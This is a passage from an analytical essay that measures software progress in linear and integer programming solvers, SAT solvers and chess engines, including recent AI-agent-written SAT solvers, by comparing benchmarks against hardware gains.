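The second and third rows suggest that progress became about three times slower after 2002. Hard models gained far more in both periods, but they show a similar slowdown. Models that took the 1997 version over 27 hours gained a factor of 528 by 2002, a doubling time of about 0.6 years. From 2002 to 2012, models that were challenging for the older version gained up to 78.6, a doubling time of about 1.6 years. (Choosing models because the old version was slow on them inflates such figures somewhat. A solver's running time can change a great deal when someone merely reorders a model's constraints, so some of these models were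 slow by bad luck.)

The test sets differ, and the time limits probably exaggerate the slowdown. In the later study, the old version hit the 10,000-second limit on 732 models, a quarter of the total, while the new version hit it on only 87. The earlier study must have allowed runs at least ten times as long, since it includes models that took over 27 hours. With longer runs, the 4.7 would have been higher.

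The earlier period also includes the 1998 release. If that release alone brought a tenfold speedup on comparable models, the other four years contributed only a factor of about 1.2 to the total factor of 12. The faster pace before 2002 would then have come mostly from clearing the backlog, and the 4.5-year doubling time would be closer to the pace of ordinary research.

The Gurobi figure seems to contradict this, but it multiplies together the speedups from each release to the next, as the 29,000-fold figure for CPLEX does. This method gives much higher totals than direct comparisons. The first row of the table directly compares the same two versions of CPLEX as the 29,000-fold figure, probably using the same test runs, and shows a gain of only 68-fold. That number is too low, because the 1991 version solved just 15 percent of the models within the time limit and the 2007 version solved 67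 percent.

An independent benchmark shows that the two vendors' figures are hard to reconcile. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019) reproduces a July 2015 test of 205 integer programs in which CPLEX took 5 percent longer than Gurobi 6.0. Gurobi's maker reports that Gurobi had become 27.6 times faster since it matched CPLEX 11.0 in speed. If so, CPLEX must have improved by a similar factor in eight years, much more than the direct comparison for 2002 to 2012 suggests. The difference between chained and direct measurement probably explains most of the conflict, so we should compare chained figures only with other chained figures.

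### Twenty years of solvers on one computer

Koch and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running old and new solvers from several vendors on the same eight-core computer. For each model, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The old solvers, all from 2000 to 2003, were CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for linear programs only, MOSEK 3.2. The new ones were CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, plus MOSEK 8.1 and the Chinese solver COPT 1.4 for linear programs. Using the fastest solver for each model measures the progress of the field rather than of one company, though a customer with a single license would not get the full benefit.

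The comparison excluded models that were too easy to time accurately and integer programs that the new solvers could not finish in six hours, which left 60 linear programs and 339 integer programs. The old and new solvers both solved 56 of the linear programs and 105 of the integer programs within 24 hours. On these, the new software was about 9 times faster for linear programs, a doubling in speed every 6.3 years, and about 50 times faster for integer programs, a doubling every 3.5 years.

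The team measured the hardware gain by running the old CPLEX on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the modern machine. The solver was about 20 times faster on the modern machine, though the factor varied from roughly 15 to 47 between models. Multiplying the hardware and software gains gives a total speedup of 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for integer programs. Hardware thus contributed more than software to the linear programming speedup over these two decades, whereas software contributed more from 1988 to 2004.

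The software gains include some adaptation to new hardware. The new programs could use all eight cores, while the old ones mostly used one. The new programs also would not run on the old 32-bit computer, so the study lacks one of the four combinations of program and computer needed to separate software gains from hardware gains. Tuning probably inflated the results as well, since vendors had worked hard on the public test models. In linear programming, according to the study, a given algorithm in a given solver had often not become faster.

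The speedup of 50 leaves out the most important change, which is in the problems the old solvers could not finish. Even on the modern computer, they failed to finish within 24 hours on 149 of the 240 integer programs in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the standard public benchmark collection. The new solvers took a mean of 104 seconds on these 149 and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes.

If these models are included in the average, the result depends almost entirely on the running time assigned to the old solver's failures. Using the time limit as the old running time gives a speedup of 37 on this collection with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If each failure counts as a hundred times the limit, the speedup is 8,125. Koch and colleagues therefore report the speedup and the number of newly solvable models separately, which is also the best practice for repeating the exercise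 in another field.

The old solvers solved only 14 more models when given 24 hours instead of two. For a customer whose model they could not solve, better software was therefore worth far more than a computer twenty times as fast. Better methods have also begun to reduce the benefit of extra cores, because they shrink the tree of subproblems and extra cores are mainly useful for searching a large tree.

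At first, no solver can handle a typical integer programming model. Then an improvement in the algorithms makes it solvable, and better software and faster hardware steadily reduce the running time. Once the model is easy to solve, further gains come mostly from hardware. The model's owner therefore sees solvers go suddenly from useless to useful, even though their average performance over hundreds of models may be improving smoothly.

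The linear program zib03 went through a similar transition. It has about 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, and when it became public in January 2008, no program could solve it. Barrier methods needed at least 256 GB of memory, which few people had. In April 2009, Christian Bliek solved it in 139 days with CPLEX by keeping the data on disk. About ten years later, modern programs solved it in 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and ample memory. This is 200 times faster, but the speedup reflects far better hardware as well as better software. The first solution also depended more on working around the memory limit and accepting a very long run than on a better algorithm.

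Koch and colleagues expect diminishing returns because each new idea helps a smaller share of models than the last. But they found that every release still brought significant improvements, and they said that hardware had "gone mostly stale".

### How quickly newcomers caught up

New companies provide a rough measure of how long it takes to implement known ideas. Rothberg, Gu and Bixby founded Gurobi in 2008. According to Mittelmann, they presented their first results late that year after 18 months of work, and Gu and Rothberg had spent nine of those months writing the code. The first release matched CPLEX 11.0, which had nearly twenty years of development behind it. Two programmers could do this because they had built much of CPLEX and knew which ideas worked, and learning that had evidently taken most of the twenty years.

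Chinese companies caught up without that advantage. Cardinal Operations released COPT in May 2019, Alibaba released MindOpt in 2020, and Huawei released OptVerse in 2021. Huang and colleagues report that each took first place in Mittelmann's public linear programming benchmark when it came out. COPT could not solve integer programs until May 2021. In the survey's latest results, COPT, OptVerse and Huawei's newer TAYLOR hold the top three positions on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark.

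These rankings cover only the solvers that take part. CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress all left the benchmarks in 2018, after Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress. Gurobi had based the claim on 99 models that it picked from the 240 in MIPLIB 2017, and it soon retracted the figures and apologized. A few months earlier, Mittelmann had measured ratios of 1.20 and 1.56 on a broader set of 220 older models. Because all three solvers are absent, first place in a later ranking doesn't prove that a newcomer overtook them. The speed of the rise still suggests that a well-funded team can get close to the frontier in about two to five years when much of the theory is public, although moving the frontier itself has taken much longer.

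### Solvers for graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once. As of 2020, no leading solver for linear or integer programs used them, according to Koch and colleagues. The simplex and barrier methods rely on matrices that are mostly zeros, in irregular patterns that suit GPUs badly. Integer programming is harder still to run on GPUs because each subproblem may need different calculations. In 2023, Gurobi still gave both reasons for not using GPUs.

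Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang got around the first obstacle with a different algorithm. Their solver, cuPDLP, takes many steps that each require little computation, mainly multiplications that a GPU can do in parallel. A version rewritten in C was about 50 percent faster and, as Huang and colleagues report, ranked first in a Mittelmann benchmark. It has a clear advantage over simplex and barrier methods on extremely large linear programs.

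GPU solvers give less accurate answers, however, typically stopping when the remaining errors are around one part in 10,000. That may be enough for a planner whose demand forecasts are off by several percent. Finding an exact corner of the feasible region, which branch and bound normally requires, takes further calculations.

GPUs had been important in scientific computing for about a decade before these solvers appeared, but the established algorithms could not use them effectively for large linear programs. This is evidence that linear programming software still had room to improve during the stall after 2004, at least for very large models solved to modest accuracy.

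### The algorithm of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released papers that settle two central questions in the theory of linear programming. They present an algorithm that solves linear programs in strongly polynomial time and disprove a conjecture about the corners that the simplex method visits. The mathematician Gil Kalai reports both results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

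The earlier polynomial methods can take more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. If the garage measured its hours to twenty decimal places, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps would rise, even though the problem would still have two variables and two resource constraints. The limit for a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm since Khachiyan's result of 1979.

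The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path of edges connects any two corners of the feasible region, however many dimensions it has. Since it is false, a simplex method that only walks from corner to corner must take more than polynomially many steps on some problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts calls the practical relevance limited and notes that the smallest counterexample has 10 to the power of 10^19 dimensions. Real simplex programs also depart from the textbook method, for example by slightly shifting the constraints, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts can run in polynomial time.

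There is no sign so far that the strongly polynomial algorithm has made any solver faster, but it was released less than two weeks ago, so this is weak evidence about its eventual value. Karmarkar's method took about seven years to reach a high-quality, generally available program, even though the algorithm was practical and had AT&T's funding.

Two facts give better reasons to doubt a large speedup. Solvers normally store each number in a fixed 64 bits, so ordinary users rarely face the slowdown that the theorem removes. The number of steps also isn't usually what makes large models slow. In the first solution of zib03, each step took 56 hours, so the 139-day run had only about 60 steps. A better limit on the number of steps would have done little to speed up that run, but faster steps would have helped a great deal.

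As far as Huang and colleagues know, no widely used solver has ever included Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, the first of the two earlier theoretical landmarks. The second, Karmarkar's method, led to the barrier methods that are now the fastest on many large problems. The simplex method has remained competitive throughout despite its poor worst-case guarantee. The decisive test of the new algorithm would be to time a working program against current simplex and barrier codes on the same machine and to the same accuracy.

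## Read the record of SAT solvers

A package manager, the program that installs software on a computer, has to follow rules about which packages work together. Suppose it has three rules for packages A, B, C and D:

- A and B together require C, so at least one of "not A", "not B" and "C" must hold.
- B requires D, so "not B" or "D" must hold.
- C and D conflict, so "not C" or "not D" must hold.

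Each rule is a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must be true. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. In this example, one does, because the manager can install A alone. Four packages allow 16 combinations, but 300 allow about 10^90, and no known method is fast on every set of clauses.

The standard method in the early 1990s was a backtracking search from around 1960. It picks a value for one variable, works out which other values the clauses force, and repeats. When it reaches a contradiction, it reverses the latest choice. Suppose the search installs A, makes thirty choices about unrelated packages, and then installs B. The second rule then forces D and the first forces C, which breaks the third, so the search removes B. If it later has to revise the thirty unrelated choices, it can hit the same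 contradiction once for every combination of them, up to a billion times.

Clause learning prevents this. After the contradiction, the solver traces the forced values back to their causes, finds that A and B can't both be installed, and adds "not A or not B" to the formula. From then on, installing A rules out B immediately. The solver can also jump back to the choice that contributed to the contradiction instead of undoing the thirty others one at a time.

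### GRASP, Chaff and the chip industry

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built clause learning into GRASP in 1996. Chaff followed in 2001 with two changes that greatly reduced the computation clause learning needed, as Fichte, Hecher and Szeider recount in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020).

Solvers spend much of their time checking which values the clauses force. A clause forces a value only when all its conditions but one have failed. Chaff therefore watches just two conditions in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them fails. It then looks for another condition to watch, and if none is left, the other watched condition must be true. A clause with fifty conditions takes little more work to monitor than a clause with three, and the solver doesn't have to update the watched conditions when it backtracks.

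Chaff also changed how the solver chooses the next variable. It gives each variable a score that rises when the variable appears in a newly learned clause and fades over time. The search therefore concentrates on the part of the formula currently causing contradictions.

Marques-Silva later timed solvers from several periods on nine formulas, with a time limit of 1,800 seconds. Grace reproduces the results, and some of the times are shown below in seconds.

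| Formula | Posit (1994) | GRASP (1996) | Chaff (2003 version) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17 | 45 |
| fifo8_300 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 349 | 39 |
| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 72 |

GRASP was at least 50 times as fast as Posit, an older backtracking solver, on all four formulas that it solved, and about 15,000 times as fast on one of them. Chaff was 11 to 99 times as fast as GRASP on three of those four. GRASP already took only 0.02 seconds on the fourth. PicoSAT, a later solver, solved one more formula than Chaff but was slower on four of the six that both solved.

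These figures probably overstate the typical gain. Three of the nine formulas come from a collection that Marques-Silva had chosen to illustrate fast progress. Grace also could not tell whether Marques-Silva ran every solver on the same computer, so hardware may account for part of the improvement.

Donald Knuth wrote solvers of several generations in the same style, which allows a cleaner measurement of clause learning. Fichte and colleagues ran them on 200 formulas with a 2019 computer. Knuth's plain backtracking solver finished 4 and his clause-learning solver finished 98. When another program simplified the formulas first, the counts were 45 and 104, so the older method could be improved considerably without clause learning.

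Chip verification, the search for errors in a circuit design before manufacture, became an important commercial use of SAT, but it is hard to say exactly when. One candidate is 1994, when a flaw in the Pentium processor's division circuit cost Intel $475 million and gave every chipmaker a reason to pay for better checking. Another is 1999, when Armin Biere and colleagues published a method of searching a hardware design for errors by translating it into SAT formulas. GRASP appeared two years after the Pentium flaw, so it predates the demand if the demand began in 1999. Chaff appeared seven years after the flaw and two years after the 1999 paper.

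Either way, the wait was much shorter than the decades cutting planes went unused in integer programming. But this is weak evidence that money produced the gain. GRASP had two authors and Chaff had five, all at universities. GRASP's success also helped make SAT attractive for checking chips in the first place, so some of the demand resulted from the faster software.

### Old solvers on new computers

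Fichte and colleagues compared software progress with hardware progress. They ran three newer solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and three older solvers on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of the 200 formulas. They also ran the newer solvers on the 2019 computer and the older solvers on the 1999 computer.

| Formulas solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
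|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **At least one older solver** | **87** | **124** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **At least one newer solver** | **124** | **198** |

The newer solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, against 80 for the older solvers on the new computer. The two groups' ranges overlap, and the solvers in each group solved 124 between them. For these formulas and this time limit, about two decades of software progress were worth roughly as much as two decades of hardware progress.

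The test counts formulas solved rather than computation saved, so the tie doesn't give a speed-up factor. The two teams may also have solved different sets of 124 formulas. The older team already had clause learning, so the contest leaves out the largest known software gain in the field.

Adding the separate gains from software and hardware also misses much of the improvement. Starting from 87 solved formulas, new software alone added 37 and new hardware alone added 37, but the two together added 111. Newer solvers are partly designed for large memories and fast processors. MapleSat is the clearest example. It was the best of the six solvers on the new computer, but on the old one it solved at most a few more formulas than GRASP.

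GRASP's results look suspicious. It solved only three more formulas on hardware twenty years newer, and on the old computer it beat both of its successors. Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. Other researchers who revived old solvers found that several silently cut off long clauses, which can make a solver report a contradiction that isn't there. If some of GRASP's answers were wrong, the older team's count of 124 is too high, and software would come out ahead of hardware.

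The choice of formulas also affects the comparison. Fichte and colleagues needed a set in which old solvers on new hardware could still solve some formulas, and they rejected recent competition formulas because many were too large for the old computer. The newer solvers would probably have had their greatest advantage on large formulas, at least on a machine with enough memory.

### Did progress stop after Chaff?

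Some experts think the field has had no major breakthrough since then. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) attributes this view to Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and to Sakallah in a 2023 seminar. Both spoke of nearly two decades without one. They created GRASP, so their standard for a breakthrough is unusually high.

Biere and colleagues set out to refute the claim. They collected competition winners from 1992 to 2022, along with other important solvers, repaired the old code, and ran everything on identical machines. The table shows how many formulas from three years' competitions were solved by some of these solvers.

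| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2011) | 75 | 212 | 191 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat MAB HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 281 |

Solvers improved on all three sets, but faster in the earlier years. On the 2022 set, they solved about 20 more formulas each year between Chaff and MiniSat, and 6.5 more each year from then until 2022. Some of this slowdown is an artifact of counting solved formulas. The easy ones run out first, so each additional one may require a larger speed-up than the last.

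Both sides can be right. On the 2022 set, the biggest jump after Chaff came between 2003 and 2005, when the highest number of formulas solved rose from 77 to 148. MiniSat alone, without simplifying the formulas first, reached 135. The size of the jump fits the claim about breakthroughs. But later, smaller gains added up, and the 2022 winner solved nearly twice as many formulas as the 2005 winner. Sakallah and Marques-Silva's account is more useful for forecasting the next breakthrough, while the museum's results are more useful for deciding whether to upgrade a solver.

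Some recent progress may also come from tuning solvers to particular test sets. The 2022 winner solved 29 more formulas than the 2020 winner on the 2020 set, which developers could study in the meantime. It solved only 5 more on the 2022 set and 2 fewer on the 2019 set.

In Grace's competition data, the steady gains are 5 to 15 percent a year overall, which implies a doubling time of about 5 to 14 years. The detailed results show faster gains on industrial and handcrafted formulas. On 189 formulas that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by an average of 19 percent a year, which doubles speed every 3.3 years. The annual fall was 13 percent from 2007 to 2009 and 36 percent from 2009 to 2011, though the organizers also switched to a newer computer in 2011.

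Solving times fell faster on harder formulas, by 24 percent a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds and by 9 percent on those that had taken less than one. The averages leave out formulas that no earlier solver could finish. A doubling time of three to five years seems a fair estimate for this period, close to the 3.5 years that Koch and colleagues measured for integer programs over two decades.

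### AI agents write the solvers

If human developers had already found nearly all the possible improvements to SAT solvers, AI agents working on the same programs should find few more. Researchers have tested this several times.

Early attempts to improve solvers with language models changed only small parts of a solver. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) used a language model to modify the code of Z3, a widely used solver, and improved its PAR-2 score by 11 percent. PAR-2 is the average running time, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. *AutoSAT* (Yiwen Sun and colleagues, 2026) used one to rewrite the rules that guide the search. The resulting solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but beat Kissat, a much newer solver, on only 4.

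Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave agents whole solvers to work on. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition and revised them over 70 cycles. In each cycle the agents planned and coded a change, then a cluster of 800 processors tested the new version on 400 formulas in about an hour. Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents combined strengths of the five original solvers.

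The best three versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition formulas, which the agents had not seen. The official gold and silver medalists solved 334 and 331 in the same test. The best version's lead of 13 formulas over the gold medalist equals about two years of ordinary progress at the museum's later rate of 6.5 formulas a year. This conversion is rough because the formulas differ from year to year.

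Results from the 2026 competition suggest how much faster a solver must be to gain such a margin. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a participating research group, the best single-core solver finished 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The best 32-core solver finished 300 within 1,000 seconds each, using up to 6.4 times as much processor time to solve 24 more. If processor time and formulas solved were similarly related in 2025, SATLUTION's 13 extra formulas correspond to a speed-up of perhaps two to three times.

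Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, but language models had optimized the gold medalist, AE-Kissat-MAB. The comparison therefore understates how much AI had already contributed. On the other hand, people wrote SATLUTION's initial rules, correctness checks and testing system. In an early trial of 20 cycles without the rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 made the solver significantly worse.

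For 2026, the organizers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which can't win the regular prizes, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The main track winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds symmetries in a formula so the solver can avoid repeating equivalent searches.

Much larger gains have come from giving up generality. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) took over 31,000 formulas from the SAT community's benchmark database, which groups them into 189 families by origin. They had agents write a new solver for each family using 80 percent of its formulas, then tested the solver on the rest. The baseline for each family was whichever of the last four competition winners did best on that 80 percent.

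The specialized solvers' PAR-2 scores were on average 12 times better than the baseline's, or 5 times better including the time to check each answer. These ratios don't measure speed-up alone, because PAR-2 counts a formula as 1,200 seconds if the baseline failed to finish it in 600. The specialized solvers beat the baseline on 121 of the 189 families. Each one took an average of an hour and a half to produce and cost an average of $37.

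The agents got these results with known methods rather than new algorithms. Many of the solvers recover the original problem from the formula. For example, one family of formulas encodes whether a given number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver works only with the thousands of clauses and may search for hours. The specialized solver identifies the chessboard problem and shows that the rooks can't fit because there are more rooks than rows.

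This looks like an unusual kind of theoretical backlog. A technique that helps with only a few formulas was hardly worth maintaining in a general solver, so developers left it out even when they knew about it. Agents have made the programming so much easier that such techniques can now be worth implementing. In simulations by Green and colleagues, writing a new solver was the best strategy for most families of formulas once a user had more than about 2,000 to solve.

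But most of the specialized programs reject formulas from other families, so the fivefold gain does not measure how much general-purpose solvers could improve. However, Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred of their prototypes into a general solver, which they report won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. This was probably the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since the Satsuma and Kissat combination won the main track overall.

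Gains on benchmarks don't always reach customers. When researchers put specialized solvers into five real systems and tested them on new cases, the solvers beat the existing software in only two systems, both of which check whether circuits are equivalent. Some of the other systems already had faster methods, such as reusing work from one formula to the next.

Agents can also shorten the time a newcomer needs to catch up. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a solver that agents wrote for a related problem, whose conditions can be linear inequalities as well as true-or-false variables. After about a month and roughly a thousand revisions, the solver outperformed the winner of that category in the 2026 competition. By comparison, well-funded teams needed about two to five years to approach the frontier in linear and integer programming. The agents needed considerable human supervision because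 they usually wrote a naive version of each method first and had to make it efficient afterwards. They may have benefited from existing solvers' code in their training data, although the developers saw no sign that the agents simply copied it.

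## Read the record of chess engines

Unlike a SAT solver, which can fail to settle a formula, a chess engine always produces a move, so testers have to measure how good its moves are. An engine has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search tries each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line of play, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The engine then plays the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies it has found.

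The number of lines grows too fast for an engine to examine them all. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, skips most of them. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps it half a pawn ahead. It starts on a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies leaves it a pawn behind. It can drop the second move immediately, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better. Developers can make an engine more efficient by skipping more useless lines, evaluating positions more accurately or speeding up the code.

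### Turning rating points into computation

Elo ratings summarize game results. If player A is rated D points above player B, A's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent. A lead of 400 gives 91 percent, or odds of ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. *PAWN* (2026) puts the first version of Stockfish, a free engine released in 2008, at about 2,747 and version 18 at 3,692. With that gap, the first version would probably win none of 100 games against version 18.

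To express a rating gain as a gain in software efficiency, we can ask how much extra computation would have raised the old version's rating by the same amount. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a relation measured on Stockfish:

factor = exp(Elo gain / 143).

For a gain of 200 points, exp(200/143) is about 4, so the new version plays as well as the old one would with about four times the computation. Doubling the computation adds about 99 points.

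The constant 143 fits tests of small speed-ups (4 to 16 percent) in games with one minute per player plus a small increment for each move. In *Useful data*, a collection of test results from Stockfish's developers, a 1 percent speed-up gains 1.43 points in such games but 2.10 points in ten-second games. At the ten-second rate, 200 points correspond to a speed-up of only 2.6 times.

The relation is also unreliable for large gains. In another of the developers' tests, eight times as much thinking time raised Stockfish's rating by 218 points, while the formula predicts 297. Converting 218 points to thinking time with the formula gives a factor of 4.6 instead of 8. Each doubling adds fewer points as engines search more positions. For the engine Houdini 3, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, but going from 2 million to 4 million added only 79.

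### Kasparov's level on a 1994 computer

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke wanted to know how much of that hardware a modern program would have needed. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes the experiment, in which Stockfish 8, from 2016, played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and several older engines. Hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could examine, then matched those limits to the speeds of old computers.

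Stockfish 8 still had a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary personal computer in 1997. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, the best program running on hardware of its day did not pass 2,850 until 2006. Hippke puts the maximum gap at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in computation. Chess software in the mid-1990s could therefore have been at least a hundred times more efficient at this level of play.

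Hippke slowed the program down instead of running it on a real 486, and gave the slowed versions as much memory as the fast ones. Memory probably matters little here, because a slower computer has fewer positions to store. When Stockfish's developers cut the working memory of version 15.1 from 64 MB to 1 MB, it lost 48 points in one-minute games. Matching speeds to calendar years is less certain. Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021 and got somewhat different numbers, though the overall pattern was similar.

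The Stockfish team made a comparable estimate for version 11, the last major release without a neural network. The team thought the engine, running on a modern four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. For comparison, Hippke's 486 is about 1,500 times slower than a 2019 computer.

The software gain depends on how fast the hardware is. The gap shrinks on even older computers, such as 386 machines, because they can examine too few positions for good search methods to help much.

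### An old engine on a new computer

Christiano had also asked for the opposite comparison, with an old engine on modern hardware. Hippke tried this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), using Rebel 6.0, a strong engine from the 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish. This result shows that the old engine is weaker, but not how much extra computation it would need to play evenly with Stockfish.

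A comparison of two versions of Stockfish worked better. Version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match version 13, from 2021. That is five doublings in eight years, or one every 1.6 years. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, or three doublings. Software therefore contributed five of the eight combined doublings.

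Hippke instead measures the progress in rating points and attributes 50 to 70 percent of it to software. The range is wide because Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead of Stockfish 3 on a rating list that includes many engines, but 631 points ahead in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions. The conversion formula turns these leads into factors of 14 and 83, compared with the measured factor of 32. Hippke's games all gave each player 30 seconds or less, and the factor of 32 also includes some adaptation to faster computers.

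### Could the ideas have come sooner?

A 1994 computer was fast enough to run a program at Kasparov's level, but finding the ideas in that program took far more computation than running it. Chess programs improve mainly through many small changes, and a developer needs a huge number of games to tell a small improvement from luck. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) reports a 60,000-game test with a margin of error of about 2 Elo points. With 100 games, the margin would be around 50 points, and a developer could easily reject a good change or keep a bad one.

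Stockfish's developers solved this problem in 2013 with Fishtest, a network of computers whose owners donate processor time. Anyone can propose a change. Fishtest then plays the changed version against the current one, often for tens of thousands of games, and the developers accept the change only if the evidence is strong enough. The tests are typically designed to detect gains of one or two points.

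By November 2026, Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time to play over 10.3 billion games, or about a minute per game. Hippke's figures suggest that one core of a good 2021 processor runs Stockfish about 700 times as fast as a 1995 Pentium. At that ratio, a test of 20,000 such games would have taken one Pentium nearly thirty years. A developer in the 1990s could have used much shorter games, but would then have been tuning the program for weaker play.

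So repeating Fishtest's work was not feasible in 1994, but it probably was a few years before 2013. In its first months the network peaked at 41 active machines with 136 cores, which a university or a company could have assembled earlier. When the Stockfish team announced Fishtest, it credited the public part of the project more than the hardware, saying that opening up development had attracted many people within a few weeks. Stockfish gained 120 points in the twelve months after Fishtest began, equivalent to about 2.3 times as much computation. Better organization, rather than faster computers, thus made these gains possible.

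Fishtest also provides a daily measure of effort, which the solver records lack. Erdil and colleagues find that completed tests grew by about 23 percent a year between 2013 and 2024, while Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55 percent a year. Their statistical model provides some evidence that more testing led to faster progress. But promising ideas can also attract more testing, which may partly explain the relationship.

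### The neural network from Japanese chess

Until 2020, experts wrote Stockfish's evaluation function by hand, with rules for factors such as piece activity and the stage of the game. A neural network can learn a more accurate evaluation from examples, but alpha-beta search may need to evaluate millions of positions a second, so a network that takes a tenth of a second per position is too slow. DeepChess, an earlier engine that combined a neural network with alpha-beta search, reached grandmaster level but never came close to the best programs.

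In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a large neural network and a different search method. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero showed how much an engine could gain from evaluating positions better, but it ran on Google's special AI chips, so few chess players could have run it at home.

In 2018 Yu Nasu, who worked on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, proposed the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, which is fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. Its inputs record where every other piece stands in relation to each king. When a knight moves, only a few of these inputs change, so the program subtracts the contribution of the knight's old square from the first layer's totals and adds that of the new square instead of recalculating the whole layer. That layer has over 10 million weights, while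 the remaining layers have fewer than 20,000 in total.

*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) explains the other source of speed. The later layers use 8-bit whole numbers, and modern processors have instructions, introduced for video and other multimedia, that multiply many of these at once. In a 2023 version of Stockfish, turning off the incremental updates reduced search speed by 46 percent and playing strength by about 68 points. Even with both techniques, NNUE was about half as fast as the handwritten evaluation, according to *Chess AI* (2021), but its greater accuracy more than made up for the lost speed.

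The idea reached chess through people who worked on shogi. Motohiro Isozaki had used Stockfish's open-source search code in a shogi engine and helped Nasu add the network to it. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a chess programming wiki article, Isozaki predicted in 2019 that NNUE could make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. Hisayori Noda built a working version for Stockfish 10 that year. Most chess programmers paid little attention until mid-2020, partly because Nasu's paper was in Japanese and nobody knew whether the method would suit chess. In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added NNUE to the main program after measuring a gain of 93 points in fast games.

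This was a theoretical backlog of about two years, compared with decades for cutting planes. More money might have shortened it, since someone could have found the gain in 2018 with a translator and a few weeks of programming.

But the invention itself depended on work done outside computer chess, including shogi programming, neural network research, and processor features that chipmakers had added for other customers. Stockfish has since relied heavily on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. For version 14, the Stockfish team trained the network partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, using a new training program for graphics processors. For version 19, released in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a Leela network. Fishtest's count of tests leaves out nearly all of this work, so dividing Stockfish's progress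 by Fishtest's growth makes chess research look more productive than it was.

NNUE would also have been of little use in 1994. The first layer's weights alone take up about 21 MB, more memory than most home computers then had, and a 486 lacks the instructions that make the calculation fast. This doesn't affect Hippke's result, because Stockfish 8 used a handwritten evaluation.

### How large the jumps were

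AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found none equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, equal to about four years of progress, came in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points after decades of gains averaging fewer than 60 points a year. The leading program that year was Deep Rybka 3, but the association had also replaced its 1.2 GHz test computer with a 2.4 GHz four-core machine, so better software can account for only part of the jump.

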